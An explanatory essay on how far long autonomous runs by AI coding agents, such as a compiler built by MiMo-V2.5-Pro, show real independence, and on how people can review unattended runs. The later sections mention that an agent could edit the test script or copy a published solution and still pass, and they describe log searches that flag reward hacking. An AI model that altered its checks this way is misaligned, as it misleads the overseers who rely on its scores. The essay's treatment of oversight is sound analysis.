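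A model can also succeed once at a long task without having a long horizon. If a task would take an expert 20 hours, the invented model above, with its two-hour horizon, has a 9% chance of succeeding in one attempt and a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Xiaomi hasn't said how many attempts it made, so the run is compatible with a wide range of horizons.

Xiaomi's estimate of "several days" for the regulator refers to a trained designer, so it is a better baseline than the student's weeks, but it is rough and comes from the company whose model did the job. Xiaomi gives no separate estimate for the video editor.

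### Why the compiler suited an agent

The project gave the model an exact description of the result. If the model wasn't sure how to initialize an array or when to skip evaluating part of a condition, the definition of the SysY language could settle the question, as long as it was in the prompt or the model remembered it from training. A programmer on an ordinary project often has to ask what the customer wants, and the customer may not know.

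The course's nine levels also let an agent finish variables before loops, and loops before arrays, so it usually has a working program to return to. Tests give exact feedback within minutes, while a company that changes its prices may wait months to learn whether the decision was good and still not know why sales rose.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro also didn't have to work with other people. No colleague edited the same file, and no user complained that a new version had broken something. Anthropic's 16 agents did share code, and they overwrote one another's fixes to their C compiler. Mistakes also had little consequence for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, since a broken student compiler harms nobody and the model could restore the previous version.

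METR's tasks have many of the same advantages. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways they differ from real work, including automatic scoring, no interaction with other agents, few limits on resources, and little punishment for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, because plenty of paid programming has clear requirements and tests. But these differences are still good reasons to be cautious about generalising from the compiler run to other kinds of work.

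### When the goal is unclear

Agents do worse when nobody can check the result automatically. METR found that agents had more trouble with messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to accept.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

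Training probably explains part of this difference. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, which is easy to produce for a program and hard for a research plan. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

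The best evidence from everyday work comes from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. So even programming can be difficult for an agent when the program has to fit into a large existing system.

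These figures put the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's work at perhaps two or three hours, around a tenth of METR's 27 hours. But METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the project. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the exact field may be up to ten times faster than METR's professionals, which could account for nearly all of the gap.

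It can't account for the gap at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Real work therefore seems to reduce an agent's reliability more than its chance of occasionally finishing a long task, and leaving an agent alone all afternoon requires reliability.

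### Correcting mistakes and setting goals

The compiler run arguably shows the most important part of autonomy. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. MiMo-V2.5-Pro seems to have done this. It went from 96 failed tests to none, including two that it broke along the way and then fixed. We would normally say that a programmer who did the same had worked independently, even if an employer had chosen the project and provided the tests.

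But people had already made many of the decisions that are hardest to delegate. Xiaomi chose the project. Teachers at Peking University had designed the intermediate language, written the tests and planned a sensible order for building the parts. The harness carried out the model's requests and determined when the run could end. As far as Xiaomi's account shows, the model never had to say that the project was a bad idea or notice that the tests checked the wrong thing, as an employee could.

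I think the first reading is right about methods and the second about goals.

The compiler run is decent evidence that the model can correct itself for hours against an exact standard that someone else has set, but it is hardly any evidence that the model can set a good standard itself.

The video editor could have been evidence of autonomy. The model got only a few simple prompts, so it had to decide many things itself, such as whether cutting a clip should leave a gap in the timeline, where a different agent might have asked the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. An agent that works for 11.5 hours without asking anything is more independent, but it may also spend most of that time building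 something the user didn't want.

### Reviewing a run that nobody watched

A person who comes back after 4.3 hours finds a compiler, a test score and a record of 672 actions. Reading that record at 30 seconds per action would take 5.6 hours, longer than the run. Reading the video editor's record at the same rate would take nearly 16 hours. A faster model would be no easier to watch live, since the imagined 72-minute run would have one action about every six seconds.

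Approving each action in advance has the same problem. Claude Code asks for approval by default, but Anthropic found that new users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step.

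Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells an agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion. It is probably right about long runs, though, because few people could approve 672 actions in an afternoon and still read the last hundred carefully.

Users who gave Claude Code new instructions mid-task most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In an unattended run, no one is there to interrupt, so an agent that misunderstands the task in the first ten minutes can carry on for hours.

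The person in charge therefore has to do more before the run starts. They can put the agent on an isolated computer, without passwords or access to other people's files, and block the network if the job doesn't need it. They can also make the agent wait for permission before doing anything irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 672 calls would include about five, few enough for a person to check properly, though a compiler project shouldn't need any.

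Tests can show whether the compiler works but not how the agent made it. The agent could have downloaded a published solution or changed the test script and still received the same score. Its transcript doesn't always reveal this. In the Claw-Eval experiment, a grader without the system logs missed 44% of safety violations. A reviewer also needs records of which files changed and which outside computers the agent contacted.

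To review more runs than people can read, METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible reward hacking, and several people then examine the flagged runs. A reviewer could similarly search the compiler's log for network access, edits to the tests and calls to an existing compiler, then read those parts closely. This might reduce the 672 actions to a few dozen, though it would miss any trick that nobody had thought to search for.

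Honest mistakes are a problem too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain errors that take people substantial effort to correct. Software is one of the easier fields to check for errors because a reviewer can run the result. Anthropic points out that in some other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

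Even within software, the effort of checking varies a lot. A reviewer can test the compiler on random programs without reading any of its code, but would have to try the video editor's features by hand and read the program. Reading its 8,192 lines at 300 lines an hour would take about 27 hours, more than twice as long as the model took to write them.
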